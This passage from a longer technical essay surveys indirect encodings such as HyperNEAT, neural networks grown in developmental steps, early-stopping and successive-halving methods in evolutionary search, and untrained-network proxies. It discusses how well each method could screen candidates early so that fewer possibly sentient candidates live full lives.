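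A good encoding can also avoid producing many of the bad bodies. Debnath and Choudhury's genome holds rules that space the legs evenly around the body. Between 1% and 13% of the eight-legged robot bodies built from these rules met several requirements at once, depending on how strict the requirements were. When the genome instead listed 64 separate numbers for the legs, none of 6,000 random bodies passed at any level of strictness. In a related test, a simple program with the same spacing rule written in by hand did about as well as the full genome, and it lost most of its advantage when the researchers randomised the angles of the legs. The benefit therefore came from the spacing rule, which someone had to know would help.

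## HyperNEAT and grown neural networks: what a compact genome reveals before it is built

Debnath and Choudhury's genome uses a spacing rule to place a robot's legs without listing each one. HyperNEAT, a method for evolving neural networks, similarly uses a small formula as its genome instead of listing every connection between neurons. A program can use the formula to calculate how strongly any two neurons would be connected without running the network. Other methods grow a network from one or a few cells, so evaluators can also score its embryonic stages.

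### A network calculated from coordinates

HyperNEAT builds on NEAT, an older method with a direct encoding (one gene per connection). In HyperNEAT, the genome is instead a *compositional pattern-producing network* (CPPN), a formula assembled from simple functions such as waves and bell curves. The programmer lays out the neurons at chosen positions, like pins on a board, so that each one has coordinates. *Generative NeuroEvolution for Deep Learning* (2013) describes how the program then makes the connections. It goes through every possible pair of neurons, enters their coordinates into the CPPN, and uses the result as the strength of the connection:

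connection strength = CPPN(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

Suppose a swimming creature has three light sensors at x = −1, 0 and 1, and behind them three motor neurons at the same x positions, each driving a paddle. Evolution has produced a very simple CPPN that ignores y:

connection strength = 1 − |x₁ − x₂|

Here x₁ is the position of the sensor and x₂ that of the motor neuron. The left sensor's connection to the left motor neuron has a strength of 1 − 0 = 1. Its connection to the right motor neuron has a strength of 1 − 2 = −1, which means that it suppresses that neuron. The program calculates all nine connections this way:

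| | Left motor neuron | Middle motor neuron | Right motor neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Middle sensor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right sensor | −1 | 0 | 1 |

When light falls on the left sensor, the left paddle strokes harder and the right one more weakly, so the creature turns right, away from the light.

Now suppose the programmer puts 101 sensors and 101 motor neurons in the same two rows. The genome stays the same, but the program uses it to calculate 10,201 connections instead of nine, and the creature still turns away from light. A direct encoding would need 10,201 genes. *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci, 2009) reported much larger networks, with over eight million connections, that succeeded at a visual discrimination task.

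### What a program can check before running the network

A CPPN determines each component of the phenotype independently of the others (Stanley, 2007), so inspection takes little computation. A program could calculate a thousand randomly chosen connections out of eight million and get a fair idea of the overall pattern. It could check whether the left side mirrors the right, or whether the sensors connect to the motor neurons at all, much as Taylor and Massey's program checked for neurons connected to joints.

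A program could also calculate all the connections and check them before sending any signals through the network. The connections would be only a list of numbers at that stage, so a rejected candidate's brain would never run, as with the virtual creatures that Sims's program rejected before simulation.

Regular patterns are especially easy to detect this way, and they have some value. Clune's *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks with Generative Encodings Inspired by Developmental Biology* studies how regularity lets encodings of this kind outperform direct ones, and whether a bias towards regularity hurts on some problems. Such a bias could also hurt a screen that favoured regular wiring. If a task required a creature to treat left and right differently, for example, a score for symmetry might reject the candidates best suited to it.

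In the original HyperNEAT, a person has to choose where the neurons go. ES-HyperNEAT, which Sebastian Risi and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2012, uses the CPPN to place them. According to *Bio-Inspired Palette Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (2026), the program repeatedly divides the board into quarters and places neurons where the CPPN's output varies a lot. Suppose a sensor's connections would have a strength of 0.5 everywhere in the left half of the board, but anything from −1 to 1 in the top right corner. The program would soon stop dividing the left half, because more neurons there would only repeat the same connection, but it would keep dividing the corner and place neurons there. A mutation can therefore change how many neurons the creature has, and the program can count them before running anything.

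More recent versions let the same small genome determine more. In *Per-Node Activation Function Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (2026), it also selects one of 18 functions for each neuron, which sets how the neuron responds to its inputs. (The stopping rule of Claret, Gygax and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stopping Thresholds for ES-HyperNEAT*, judges whole evolutionary runs by their first generations, not single genomes.)

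The network does not develop in any of these versions. A CPPN describes a pattern like those that development produces, but without simulating the process. The program may calculate the connections one after another, but the order makes no difference. A half-finished list of connections is not an earlier developmental stage of the network, so, as with Sims's creatures, evaluators have no embryo to screen.

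### Small mutations with large effects

Shulman and Bostrom's shortcut scores a new genome by the past performance of similar ones, which works only if similar genomes perform alike. An encoding has high *locality* if small changes to the genome usually cause small changes to the phenotype.

Compact genomes can have very low locality. Suppose a mutation changes one sign in the swimmer's CPPN:

connection strength = 1 − |x₁ + x₂|

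In the small network, the four connections between the outer sensors and the outer motor neurons all change sign. Light on the left now strengthens the right paddle, so the creature swims towards the light instead of away from it. In the large network, 10,000 of the 10,201 connections change. Only those that start or end exactly in the middle stay the same. In a direct encoding, a mutation to one gene would have changed one connection.

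A screen that compared genomes would predict that these two swimmers behave alike, because their genomes differ by a single sign. If the test rewarded swimming towards light and the original had failed it, the screen would reject a mutant that would pass.

Other mutations to the same genome hardly change behaviour. Raising the 1 to 1.01 changes all 10,201 connections, but only by 0.01 each, and the creature would swim almost exactly as before. So the number of connections a mutation affects is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

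With HyperNEAT, a program can partly get around low locality by comparing wiring instead of genomes. A sample of a few dozen connections would show that the two swimmers are wired very differently, but not which one swims towards the light, unless the program already had results from creatures with similar wiring. Wiring also has locality problems, since reversing one critical connection can ruin a good network.

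Locality can also change as a population evolves. Biologists use the term *canalization* for development's tendency to channel variation in some directions and resist it in others. For example, a mutation might lengthen both legs instead of one. Alexander Riegler argues that canalization is indispensable to evolution in both biological and artificial complex systems. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017), in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, reported that it arose in a system with a generative (indirect) encoding. If canalization suppresses disastrous mutations, genome similarity should become a better predictor as evolution proceeds, which could partly offset the fall in correlation that selection causes.

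Measuring locality is simple in principle. A programmer would make one mutation in each of a few hundred genomes, then test both the original and the mutant. The correlation between their fitness scores would be the r in the earlier calculation, for a screen that predicts each new candidate's fitness from its parent's. But each pair requires simulating two mature organisms, or only one if the program has already tested the parent.

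### Growing a network in steps

Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen classified developmental encodings in *A Taxonomy for Artificial Embryogeny* (2003). Some encodings use grammar-like rules that replace each part with several others. Others simulate cell chemistry, so that cells respond to signals from their neighbours. The taxonomy compares encodings on five dimensions: how a cell acquires its final role, how connections find their targets, the timing and order of events, how robust development is to variation (canalization), and how genomes become more complex over generations. Timing matters most for early screening, because a program can't score a trait before it appears.

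Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023), in *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, grew networks from a single neuron. Every cell carries a copy of the same small program, much as the cells of an animal carry the same DNA, and it has a *state*, a list of numbers that changes during growth. In the version that they trained by evolution, one cycle of growth goes like this:

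1. Neighbouring cells exchange information about their states and update them, often enough for information to cross the whole network.
2. Each cell's copy of the program decides from the cell's state whether it will divide.
3. Each new cell connects to its parent and its parent's neighbours.
4. The program sets the strength of the connection between two cells from both of their states.
5. In some versions, it removes weak connections.

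The network is small but complete at the end of each cycle, so that is the natural point to pause and score it.

Najarro and colleagues used this method to evolve a controller for CartPole, a standard task in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The successful network grew in four cycles from one neuron to two, four, five and finally ten, with 33 connections. It achieved the maximum score of 500 in all 100 trials.

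A program could have paused this network after any of the first three cycles, but it couldn't have tested the network properly. CartPole needs four input neurons, for the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation, and two output neurons, one for each direction. Even the five-neuron embryo is one short. Any early score would have to come from the embryo's structure or the states of its cells, and researchers would first have to find out which of these predict good balancing.

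Najarro and colleagues also trained a version of their system with gradient-based learning, which adjusts the genome gradually instead of selecting among random variants. They trained a separate genome for each length of growth. On CartPole, the average score was 123 with one growth step, 334 with 24 and 500 with 48. On a spacecraft-landing task, it rose from 24 with one step to 130 with 48, then fell to 110 with 128. Because no single organism was tested at several ages, these results don't show how well an embryo's score predicts an adult's. They do suggest that size alone would be a poor way to score an embryo, since the largest network in the landing task, with 77 neurons, did worse than one with 37.

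Growth also makes the adult harder to inspect. A program can calculate any connection directly from a CPPN, but it generally has to run every cycle of a growing network to produce the adult. Najarro and colleagues cite Stephen Wolfram's work on cellular automata, grids of cells that follow simple local rules, where the final state can depend on growth in a way that makes direct calculation impossible.

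The genomes aren't always compact either. The CartPole genome contained 162 numbers and grew a network with 33 connections, while the landing-task genome contained 868 numbers and grew 78 connections. At this size, a direct list of the connections would have been shorter, though Najarro and colleagues expect that longer growth could produce networks larger than their genomes.

### What an embryo could be scored on

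In *Growing Artificial Neural Networks for Control*, Nisioti, Plantec and colleagues (2024) grew controllers over 15 steps for harder tasks, including making simulated animals run. In a naive version of the method, the cells' states quickly became identical, which may be a warning sign in young networks. Identical cells make identical decisions, so the connections all grew to enormous strengths or effectively disappeared, and the controller was useless.

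They tried two remedies. Each starting cell received a permanent label that its descendants inherited, and a cell that had just divided or changed could stop its neighbours from doing the same for two steps. The method produced good controllers in all four tasks with the labels, but did not improve in any task without them.

A program can measure this kind of diversity in an embryo. Nisioti and colleagues calculated how far each cell's state was from the states of the ten most similar cells. In a target-reaching task with the labels removed, diversity vanished within the first growth steps unless cells could inhibit their neighbours. A screen could therefore discard networks whose cells had become identical long before step 15. But Nisioti and colleagues compared versions of the growth method, not individual candidates, and didn't measure how well diversity predicts a candidate's performance.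 Like the body checks, this screen might catch failures without helping to rank the remaining candidates.

They also compared their grown networks with networks that a similar encoding built in a single step, and found no significant difference in performance on any task. The comparison used only three training runs, so it could have missed a modest difference. If growth brings no benefit, someone who wants to avoid suffering may do better to skip it and inspect the finished wiring.

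Candidates that will develop differently can also look identical as embryos. Diego Federici found that simulated organisms evolved more easily when development had embryonic stages, with new growth programs added one at a time. Two candidates that differ only in the program for the last stage look identical at every earlier stage. An early score could still detect differences in the older programs, but it could not distinguish between the newest mutations, which may account for most of the progress.

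*MorphoNAS* (Glybovets and Medvid, 2025) shows how quickly structure appears in a network grown through simulated chemistry. Growth starts with one cell on a grid. At every step, cells release chemicals that spread and inhibit one another. A cell divides if the local concentration passes one threshold and turns into a neuron if it passes another. Neurons then extend fibres towards higher concentrations and connect to other neurons they meet. In one example, the network had one neuron at step 2, four neurons with six connections at step 10, and ten neurons with 36 connections at step 200. So 5% of the way through development, it had 40% of its final neurons but only a sixth of its final connections.

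Thresholds like these can reduce locality. In one evolved genome, cells divided when the concentration passed 0.599. A mutation that raised this number slightly would not affect a cell at 0.8, but it would stop a cell at 0.6 from dividing. If that cell was the first one, the whole body would develop late or not at all. A common mutation in MorphoNAS makes a much larger change, multiplying a number in the genome by a random factor between 0.5 and 2.

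The program did have one check before testing, which gave a fitness of zero to any grown network with too few neurons for the task's inputs and outputs. Like the check for disconnected joints in virtual creatures, this check rejects only candidates that can't do the task, but it comes after growth has finished. The example network would have failed the check for CartPole at step 10 but was large enough by step 200.

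### Fifty thousand grown networks

In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026) grew 50,000 MorphoNAS networks from random genomes of 54 numbers each and tested each network 20 times on CartPole. They classed 95.3% as weak, with average scores below 200 out of 500. Only 769, or 1.5%, scored 475 or more.

About one network in 21 scored at least 200, the threshold for competence, so a screen that recognised every weak network early would reduce the work by at most a factor of 21. This limit applies only to random genomes. When Medvid and colleagues ran evolution on the same task with populations of 50, they reached a perfect score within one or two generations. In a long evolutionary run, nearly all candidates descend from successful parents, so the share of weak networks could be very different.

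The same experiment tested whether a network's size and number of connections are enough to make it work. For each of the 2,362 competent networks, Medvid and colleagues generated five random ones with the same numbers of neurons and connections. Only 65 of these 11,810 networks were competent, or 0.56%, compared with 4.7% of the networks grown from random genomes. The difference must come from how the connections are arranged or how strong they are. The experiment can't separate these, because the random networks' connection strengths also came from a different distribution.

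This weakens the case for a screen that counts neurons and connections, though such counts might still help a little in ranking grown networks. Evolution could also produce genomes that pass such a screen without producing better controllers. In their earlier work, Glybovets and Medvid evolved genomes to grow networks with exact numbers of neurons, connections, and neurons that receive no input. Evolution hit each of their 20 targets in at least a quarter of its runs.

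Medvid and colleagues drew each of the 50,000 genomes independently, so their results don't show whether similar genomes perform alike. Their system, MorphoNAS, would be well suited to testing this because the same genome always grows the same network. Any difference in performance between an original and its mutant would have to come from the mutation or from chance in the test.

### Learning and activity before the test

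An early score also has to predict how learning will change the network. Medvid and colleagues let the connections of their grown networks change during the task, tried 75 settings of the learning rule on each network, and kept the best. Even then, the weak networks gained only 2.2 points on average. Networks that started between 350 and 450 gained about 61 points, and most that started between 350 and 475 reached at least 475.

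A network's performance at birth therefore predicted fairly well whether it was hopeless, but predicted much less well which of the good networks would end up best. No single setting of the learning rule suited them all. Using the best common setting instead of each network's own lost between 52% and 100% of the possible gain, depending on the group. Measuring performance at birth also requires running the newborn network, so it would not screen networks before any neural activity occurs.

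In other systems, performance at birth does not predict what the network can learn. *Structure as Computation* (2026) describes a simulated embryo that developed 5,000 cells, of which only 85 matured into neurons. The network at first recognised handwritten digits no better than chance, so a program that tested it on digits at birth would have discarded it, but after one pass through the training data it was right about 92% of the time.

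In *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks*, Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) extended neural developmental programs so that networks keep making and removing connections throughout life. Each network starts with random connections or none, and it has to learn from its own activity which sensor carries which information, because the initial wiring doesn't indicate this. Two individuals with the same genome can therefore start with different brains and have different experiences, which limits how accurately any score taken from the genome could predict either one's performance.

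In some experiments, Plantec and colleagues added a phase of spontaneous activity before the task began. For 100 steps, the sensory neurons produced their own signals and the network reorganised itself in response, as happens in developing animal brains. The network was therefore already working before it had any experience of the world. In the networks of Najarro and colleagues, by contrast, cells exchange information while they grow but do not process sensor signals until the test. This distinction depends on treating the program that directs their growth, which is itself a small neural network, as part of the cells' chemistry.

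If spontaneous neural activity could count as evidence of sentience, a cautious programmer would have to stop development before the spontaneous phase. In Plantec and colleagues' system, the embryo is still a random or empty network at that point. Its wiring contains no information about which candidate will do well, so the program could score only the genome.

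## Stopping weak candidates early in robot and neural network evolution

If an embryo reveals too little about a candidate, a program can start testing the candidate and stop as soon as it looks bad. Sims's program stopped testing creatures that weren't moving, and Taylor and Massey's stopped testing creatures that had fallen far behind. Researchers have since developed these rules of thumb into more general methods.

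Stopping early can mean cutting short a single organism's life or ending evolution after fewer generations than planned. If a program ends a swimmer's 60-second test after 15 seconds, it is screening that organism early. A programmer might instead plan 17 generations and stop after three because nothing has learned to swim. This prevents the other 14 generations from existing, but it is not early screening of an organism, because every swimmer in the first three generations has already taken the full test.

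### Stopping a candidate that can no longer win

The safest rule ends a test only when the candidate can no longer succeed. In *The Utility of Evolving Simulated Robot Morphology Increases with Task Complexity*, Bongard (2010) used such a rule on simulated robot arms with three to five fingers. The robots had to grasp, lift or tell apart six objects: a sphere, a cylinder and a cube, each in a large and a small size. Each run began with one object, and the program added another whenever a robot mastered the current set. Without a stopping rule, each new robot would have to try all six objects once they had all been added.

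Suppose the robots only have to grasp, and three objects are in use. Bongard's program works like this:

1. It tests a new robot on the newest object first, because the robot is most likely to do badly there.
2. For each object the robot hasn't tried, it fills in the highest possible score, 0.95.
3. It averages the three scores and compares the result with the best robot so far.
4. If even this generous average is no better, it discards the robot. Otherwise it tests the next object and calculates again.

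If the best robot averages 0.80 over three objects and a new one scores 0.30 on the first, the new robot can average at most (0.30 + 0.95 + 0.95) ÷ 3 = 0.73, since 0.95 is the most it can score on each remaining object. The program therefore discards it after the first object. A robot that scores 0.60 could still average 0.83, so it goes on to the second object. When several skills count, the program discards a robot only if some other robot is certain to be at least as good at all of them.

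This rule discards only robots that would have lost anyway, so evolution takes the same course as it would have without the rule. In the run that Bongard describes in detail, the average number of objects per robot jumped whenever the program added an object, then fell as the population mastered it. The average did not grow with the number of objects in use, and he reports that this was typical.

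Arza, Le Goff and Hart (2023), in *Generalized Early Stopping in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, consider the rule's use very limited. The score has to combine results from separate tasks so that further testing can only lower it. The losers' exact scores must not matter, as when only the best candidate breeds. The program also has to know the highest possible score. Bongard found this score by first evolving a separate population for each skill, which meant creating more robots.

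*Innocent Until Proven Guilty* (Bongard, 2011) presented a version that Bongard describes as independent of the fitness function. It gradually reduces a candidate's fitness during the test instead of adding up points, and stops only candidates guaranteed to end up worse than the current parents. The savings increased with the difficulty of the task and the number of situations in the test.

Such a guarantee saves more time when the best candidate so far is closer to the maximum. Suppose no swimmer can cover more than one metre per second, or 60 metres in a 60-second test. If the best so far has covered 45 metres, a program can stop testing a motionless swimmer after 15 seconds, since it can no longer do better than 45. If the best has covered only 10 metres, the program has to keep testing the motionless swimmer for 50 seconds. The rule therefore saves the least time at the start of evolution,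 when many candidates are hopeless.

Stopping tests early also doesn't reduce the number of robots. Bongard's 2010 experiments consisted of 8,400 runs of up to 300 generations, with 200 robots per generation, or at most about 500 million robots. The early-stopping rule shortened many of the robots' tests, but every robot had to try at least one object.

### Stopping a candidate that has fallen behind

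Arza and colleagues gave up the guarantee to get a rule that works with almost any score. Their program compares each new candidate with a record of how the best one so far was doing at the same age, and allows the newcomer some extra time, the *grace period*. It stops the test at time t if:

max{f(t), f(t − g)} < min{b(t), b(t − g)}

Here f is the new candidate's score, b is the best candidate's score, and g is the grace period. If scores can only rise, the condition simplifies to f(t) < b(t − g), which means the new candidate's score is lower now than the best candidate's score was g seconds earlier in its own test.

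Suppose the test lasts 100 seconds and the grace period is 20.

1. The first swimmer completes the test, because the program has nothing to compare it with. It covers half a metre every second, and the program records its progress.
2. The second swimmer has covered 12 metres after 50 seconds. The first had already covered 15 metres after 30 seconds, so the program stops the test.
3. The third swimmer doesn't move for 20 seconds and then swims as fast as the first. It always exactly matches the delayed record, so the program lets it finish.
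4. If a later swimmer completes all 100 seconds and covers more than 50 metres, its progress becomes the new record.

Arza and colleagues tested the rule on pole balancing, seven levels of the video game *Super Mario*, simulated animals that run or swim, wheeled robots exploring an arena, and two-dimensional creatures whose bodies evolved along with their controllers. They ran each experiment 30 times. The grace period was 5% of the full test in *Super Mario*, 130 frames for the two-dimensional creatures, and 20% of the full test in the other tasks. The rule saved up to 75% of the computing time and did not make the final result worse on any task.

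Stopping weak candidates early can save time without reducing the number of candidates created. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there, evolution with early stopping reached a given score in about half the time. But the program also tested more than twice as many candidates per hour, so it created roughly as many to reach that score as it did without early stopping. Their total time alive fell by about half.

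In some tasks the rule made no difference. In CartPole, the score is how long the pole has stayed up, so every candidate still running has the same score at the same age and none can fall behind. In one *Super Mario* level, enemies killed most weak players before the rule could stop them. For two of the simulated walkers, the standard test already ended if the walker entered an "unhealthy" state, such as falling over. When Arza and colleagues switched that check off, their rule saved a lot of time.

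The experiment with evolving bodies also included a stricter rule, which other researchers had designed for that task. It stopped any creature whose position at time t was no more than 0.04 × t. This let the program test 10 to 100 times as many creatures in the same time and cut the learning time from about three hours to 30 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for the general rule. But it also stopped slow creatures that would eventually have travelled a long way, so it selected for speed even though the researchers wanted creatures that go far.

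### What the grace period protects

With no grace period, the general rule gave worse average results than full tests on every task where it could act. A grace period of 5% gave the best results on five of ten tasks but worse results than full tests on three, with a very large drop for one simulated swimmer. A grace period of 20% did not give worse results than full tests on any task.

Arza and colleagues also recorded complete tests and calculated afterwards which candidates the rule would have stopped. With a 20% grace period, it would have kept the run's best candidate more than 80% of the time on eight of the ten tasks. This calculation directly checks for the most serious false rejection, stopping the best candidate, but it assumes that evolution would have produced the same candidates with the rule in use.

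A longer grace period won't help if good candidates have to score badly first. In a maze where the score is the straight-line distance to the exit, the right path may begin by leading away from it. Arza and colleagues did not test such a task, but they expect their rule to fail on it by stopping the candidates that had taken the right path. The rule might also stop a simulated animal that explores before it exploits what it has found.

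Early stopping can also give a weak candidate a better score than a strong one. In the pendulum task, every step subtracts between 0 and 16.27 points. Suppose a test lasts 200 steps with a grace period of 10, and the best candidate loses five points per step, ending at −1,000. A controller that does nothing loses 16.27 points per step, so the rule stops it after 15 steps, when its score is only −244. If the program uses these scores to select parents, it will favour controllers that fail quickly.

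One solution is to add a constant to the score at every step so that the total can only rise. Arza and colleagues left the scores unchanged to keep the method simple. They only required a candidate to complete the test before it could count as the best, and evolution still improved faster on this task. Someone breeding animals would have more reason to adjust the scores, since a population that evolved to fail quickly would produce many short, bad lives and no progress.

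### Racing when luck matters

*Racing* repeats tests to reduce the effect of luck on the scores, but only for candidates whose ranking is still in doubt. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, used racing to evolve controllers for a car stuck in a valley and for simulated swimmers whose body segments started out turning at random speeds.

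Suppose a program must choose the best two of six swimmers. After each round of tests, it calculates a range that probably contains each swimmer's true average score. It discards any swimmer whose range lies entirely below the ranges of two others, and selects any swimmer whose range lies entirely above those of four others. It then tests the rest again.

One way to calculate the range is Hoeffding's inequality:

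half the width of the range = R × √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2t)

R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, δ is the acceptable chance of error, and t is the number of tests. For swimmers that cover between 0 and 20 metres, with a 5% chance of error, two tests give an average accurate only to within 19 metres, which is too imprecise to be useful. Getting within two metres takes about 185 tests. The race itself uses either a slightly stricter formula, because it makes many comparisons, or an alternative that needs fewer tests when a swimmer's results are consistent.

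When a race ends with a full set of winners, they are the true best candidates with the chosen probability. The program also limits the number of tests to keep races short, starting with a limit of three. If a race reaches the limit, the program ranks candidates by average score. Every candidate completes at least two full tests before the program can discard it, so racing reduces repeated tests but doesn't stop any candidate early in its life.

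### Successive halving

Machine-learning engineers have a similar problem when they choose *hyperparameters*, the settings fixed before a network learns, such as how quickly it adjusts. Training a network for every combination would take too long. *Successive halving* trains many networks briefly, discards the worst half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one is left. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) includes it in a larger method that by default keeps a third of the networks each round instead of half.

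*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) illustrates the procedure with 81 candidates. If they were animals and a full test lasted 81 days, it would go like this:

| Day of comparison | Animals compared | Discarded | Continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 54 | 27 |
| 3 | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 27 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 81 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The animals live for a total of 297 days, whereas testing all 81 fully would take 6,561. If sentience-relevant capacities appear after day 3, 72 of the 81 stop before developing them. The other nine live for a combined 162 days after day 3, which is 2.6% of the days all 81 would have lived after day 3 without screening. This result depends heavily on when the capacities appear. If they appear between day 1 and day 3, 27 animals develop them, and if they appear on the first day, all 81 do.

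The program must pause every animal at the same age, compare them, and then resume the survivors. Arza and colleagues point out that this is often impossible with a physical robot, and that saving and reloading a simulation takes extra programming. If the program had to restart the survivors from the beginning each time, it would create 121 lives instead of 81, and 13 instead of 9 would go past day 3.

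How early a program can compare candidates depends on how much their scores will still change. Li and colleagues show that two candidates are certain to be ranked correctly once each score differs from its final value by less than half the difference between the two final scores. If two swimmers will eventually cover 10 and 12 metres, a program can rank them safely when their early scores are less than one metre from those figures. If they will cover 11.9 and 12 metres, it has to wait until the scores are less than five centimetres away. Selection makes candidates more alike, so a schedule that worked in the first generation may later discard some before they can be ranked reliably.

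Nobody knows in advance how long to wait. Hyperband therefore tries several schedules, some of which start with many candidates and discard them quickly, and others with a few that it tests for longer. For a maximum of 81 days, the five schedules are:

| Animals at the start | First comparison | Animals that live past day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | day 1 | 9 |
| 34 | day 3 | 11 |
| 15 | day 9 | 15 |
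| 8 | day 27 | 8 |
| 5 | day 81 | 5 |

In all, 48 of the 143 animals go past day 3, so about a third would reach the sentience-relevant capacities, compared with a ninth under the first schedule alone. This gives slow starters a better chance, but it requires more animals to live past day 3.

Li and colleagues found that Hyperband was 5 to 30 times as fast as popular alternatives on a range of machine-learning problems. Those alternatives mostly choose more carefully which settings to try next, so the comparison does not measure how often Hyperband discards the best candidate.

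### Stopping whole evolutionary runs

Claret and colleagues applied early stopping at the level of generations. They used ES-HyperNEAT, a version of HyperNEAT in which the genome also places the neurons, to evolve networks that recognise handwritten digits. Before each run, the experimenter has to choose 16 settings, including population size and mutation rates. These settings have over three billion possible combinations, most of which produce networks that never do better than guessing.

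The program showed each network 200 images, 20 of each digit, so guessing gives a score of 0.1. A full run lasted 17 generations. The stopping rule ends a run if the median of the best scores from its first three generations is 0.140 or less. For example, if the best scores are 0.10, 0.13 and 0.19, the median is 0.13 and the run ends, even though it was improving quickly.

To find this rule, Claret and colleagues ran 30 random combinations of settings three times each. They counted roughly the best fifth of these 90 runs, those with a final score of about 0.18 or more, as successes. On average, successful runs first did better than guessing by generation 3, so the researchers chose that generation as the stopping point. They then tried every possible threshold and kept the one that best separated the 19 successes from the 71 failures.

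They tested the rule on 180 new runs, half of which it had stopped. To count its errors, they resumed 90 stopped runs and let them finish:

| | Rule let the run continue | Rule stopped the run |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 75 | 8 |
| Unsuccessful | 14 | 83 |

(The columns add up to 89 and 91, although the text gives 90 for each.) The rule kept 75 of the 83 successful runs, a share (or *recall*) of 0.904. It cut the total number of generations by 41.6%, from 3,060 to 1,786.

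That recall is probably too high. Half of the sample consisted of runs that the rule had let through, but the rule stops far more than half of random runs, so the successes it wrongly stops would make up a larger share of all successes. The original 90 runs give a better estimate. Claret and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.788 for these runs, a measure that combines recall with the share of kept runs that succeed. With 19 successes, the only whole numbers that produce this score are 13 successes kept, six lost and one failure let through. That gives a recall of 68% and a saving of about 70%, so the rule saves more than the headline figure suggests but also misses more successes.

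Resuming the stopped runs to find these errors took 90 × 14 = 1,260 additional generations, almost as many as the 1,274 that the rule saved in this sample. With populations of 30 to 130, those additional generations contained between 38,000 and 164,000 networks. If the networks were sentient animals, the check would have cancelled nearly all of the rule's benefit, and would be worthwhile only if many later runs used the same rule.

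The rule works because most runs either learn immediately or not at all. Of the runs that still scored at the level of guessing in generation 3, 87% stayed there to the end. Claret and colleagues suggest that in a stuck run no signal gets from the input neurons to the output neurons, and small mutations rarely create a path. They inferred this from the scores and did not inspect the wiring. If they are right, a program could check the wiring for a missing path, as it can check for unconnected joints, without running three generations of networks.

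They also compared their rule with Hyperband and with a search that never stopped a run:

| | Their rule | Hyperband | No stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total generations | 10,656 | 29,574 | 40,260 |
| Average score of the best 5% of runs | 0.206 | 0.195 | not given |
| Best score | 0.225 | 0.250 | 0.275 |

The average final score was about the same with their rule as with no stopping, and they call the two equivalent. The best score matters more to someone who wants one excellent animal, and the search that used the least computation had the lowest best score. That search also ran the fewest generations, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap came from false rejections.

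The rule did much worse on runs from a search that had already found good settings. Claret and colleagues applied it to the records of 824 late runs from an earlier study. It would have saved 73% of the generations but kept only 31.1% of the best fifth of runs. It would also have stopped the best run, lowering the top score from 0.275 to 0.245. Slow starters were more common among these runs, and the threshold, which had earlier separated runs that learned from runs that only guessed, now had to pick out the better runs among good ones. Claret and colleagues propose a rule that becomes more lenient as the search improves, which would let more runs finish.

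### The controller is already running

All the lifetime rules depend on observed behaviour, so a candidate's controller is usually already running when they stop it. Bongard's three-fingered robots had ten motor neurons, which received signals from touch and distance sensors starting at the first step of the first test. Arza and colleagues' rule, with the recommended grace period, lets every candidate run for at least a fifth of its test. If a working nervous system of the right kind is enough for sentience, these rules shorten the lives of sentient candidates but don't prevent such candidates from existing.

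Stopping weak candidates early could prevent sentient lives if the relevant capacities appeared only after some growth or learning, as in the example where 72 of 81 animals stop by day 3. A programmer could also apply successive halving to growth, pausing 81 embryos after one, three and nine growth steps and comparing their structure before any sensory signals reach them. The savings would be the same if these comparisons were equally accurate, but there is less reason to expect that. A half-trained network is already attempting the task engineers will judge it on, whereas an embryo, like the young CartPole networks, may be too small to attempt it.

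## Scoring neural networks before they are trained

A complete but untrained network is also hard to test, because it does no better than guessing. But engineers who design image-recognition networks have found ways to estimate from an untrained network how well it will do after training. They can check these estimates against many thousands of networks that were later trained, so the errors are much better documented than those of the body checks or the embryo scores.

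### Searching for a good architecture

A network's *architecture* is how many layers it has, what each layer does, and which layers feed into which. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, which start out random. In *neural architecture search*, a program chooses the architecture, often by evolution. The description of the architecture serves as the genome, and mature fitness is the trained network's accuracy on images not used in training.

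Training every candidate architecture to test it takes a lot of computation. Mellor, Turner and colleagues (2020) report in *Neural Architecture Search without Training* that one pioneering search used 800 graphics processors for 28 days for this reason. A *zero-cost proxy* is a score used to rank architectures without training them, based only on their structure or a single batch of data. Computing it takes a few seconds per network.

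Researchers have trained every network in certain small families and published the results so that search methods can be compared fairly. In the NAS-Bench-201 family, each network repeats a building block with six internal links. Each link can do one of five things, such as filter the signal, pass it on unchanged or block it, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 networks. NAS-Bench-101 has 423,624. The results include networks that a screen would have discarded, so anyone can count how many good ones it would have wrongly rejected.

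### Scoring a network by its responses

Mellor and colleagues' proxy measures how differently an untrained network responds to different images. It works on networks whose neurons output zero if their total input is negative and otherwise pass the input on. Each neuron is therefore either on (1) or off (0) for a given image, and these values together form a code for that image. If two images produce the same code, the network will have trouble learning to tell them apart.

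1. The program builds the network with random connection strengths.
2. It runs a batch of images, typically 128, through the network and records the code for each.
3. For every pair of images, it counts the neurons that are in the same state for both. With N neurons, of which d differ, the count is N − d.
4. It puts these counts in a square table K, with one row and one column per image, and calculates the score:

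s = log |K|

|K| is the table's determinant, which is larger when different images have less in common.

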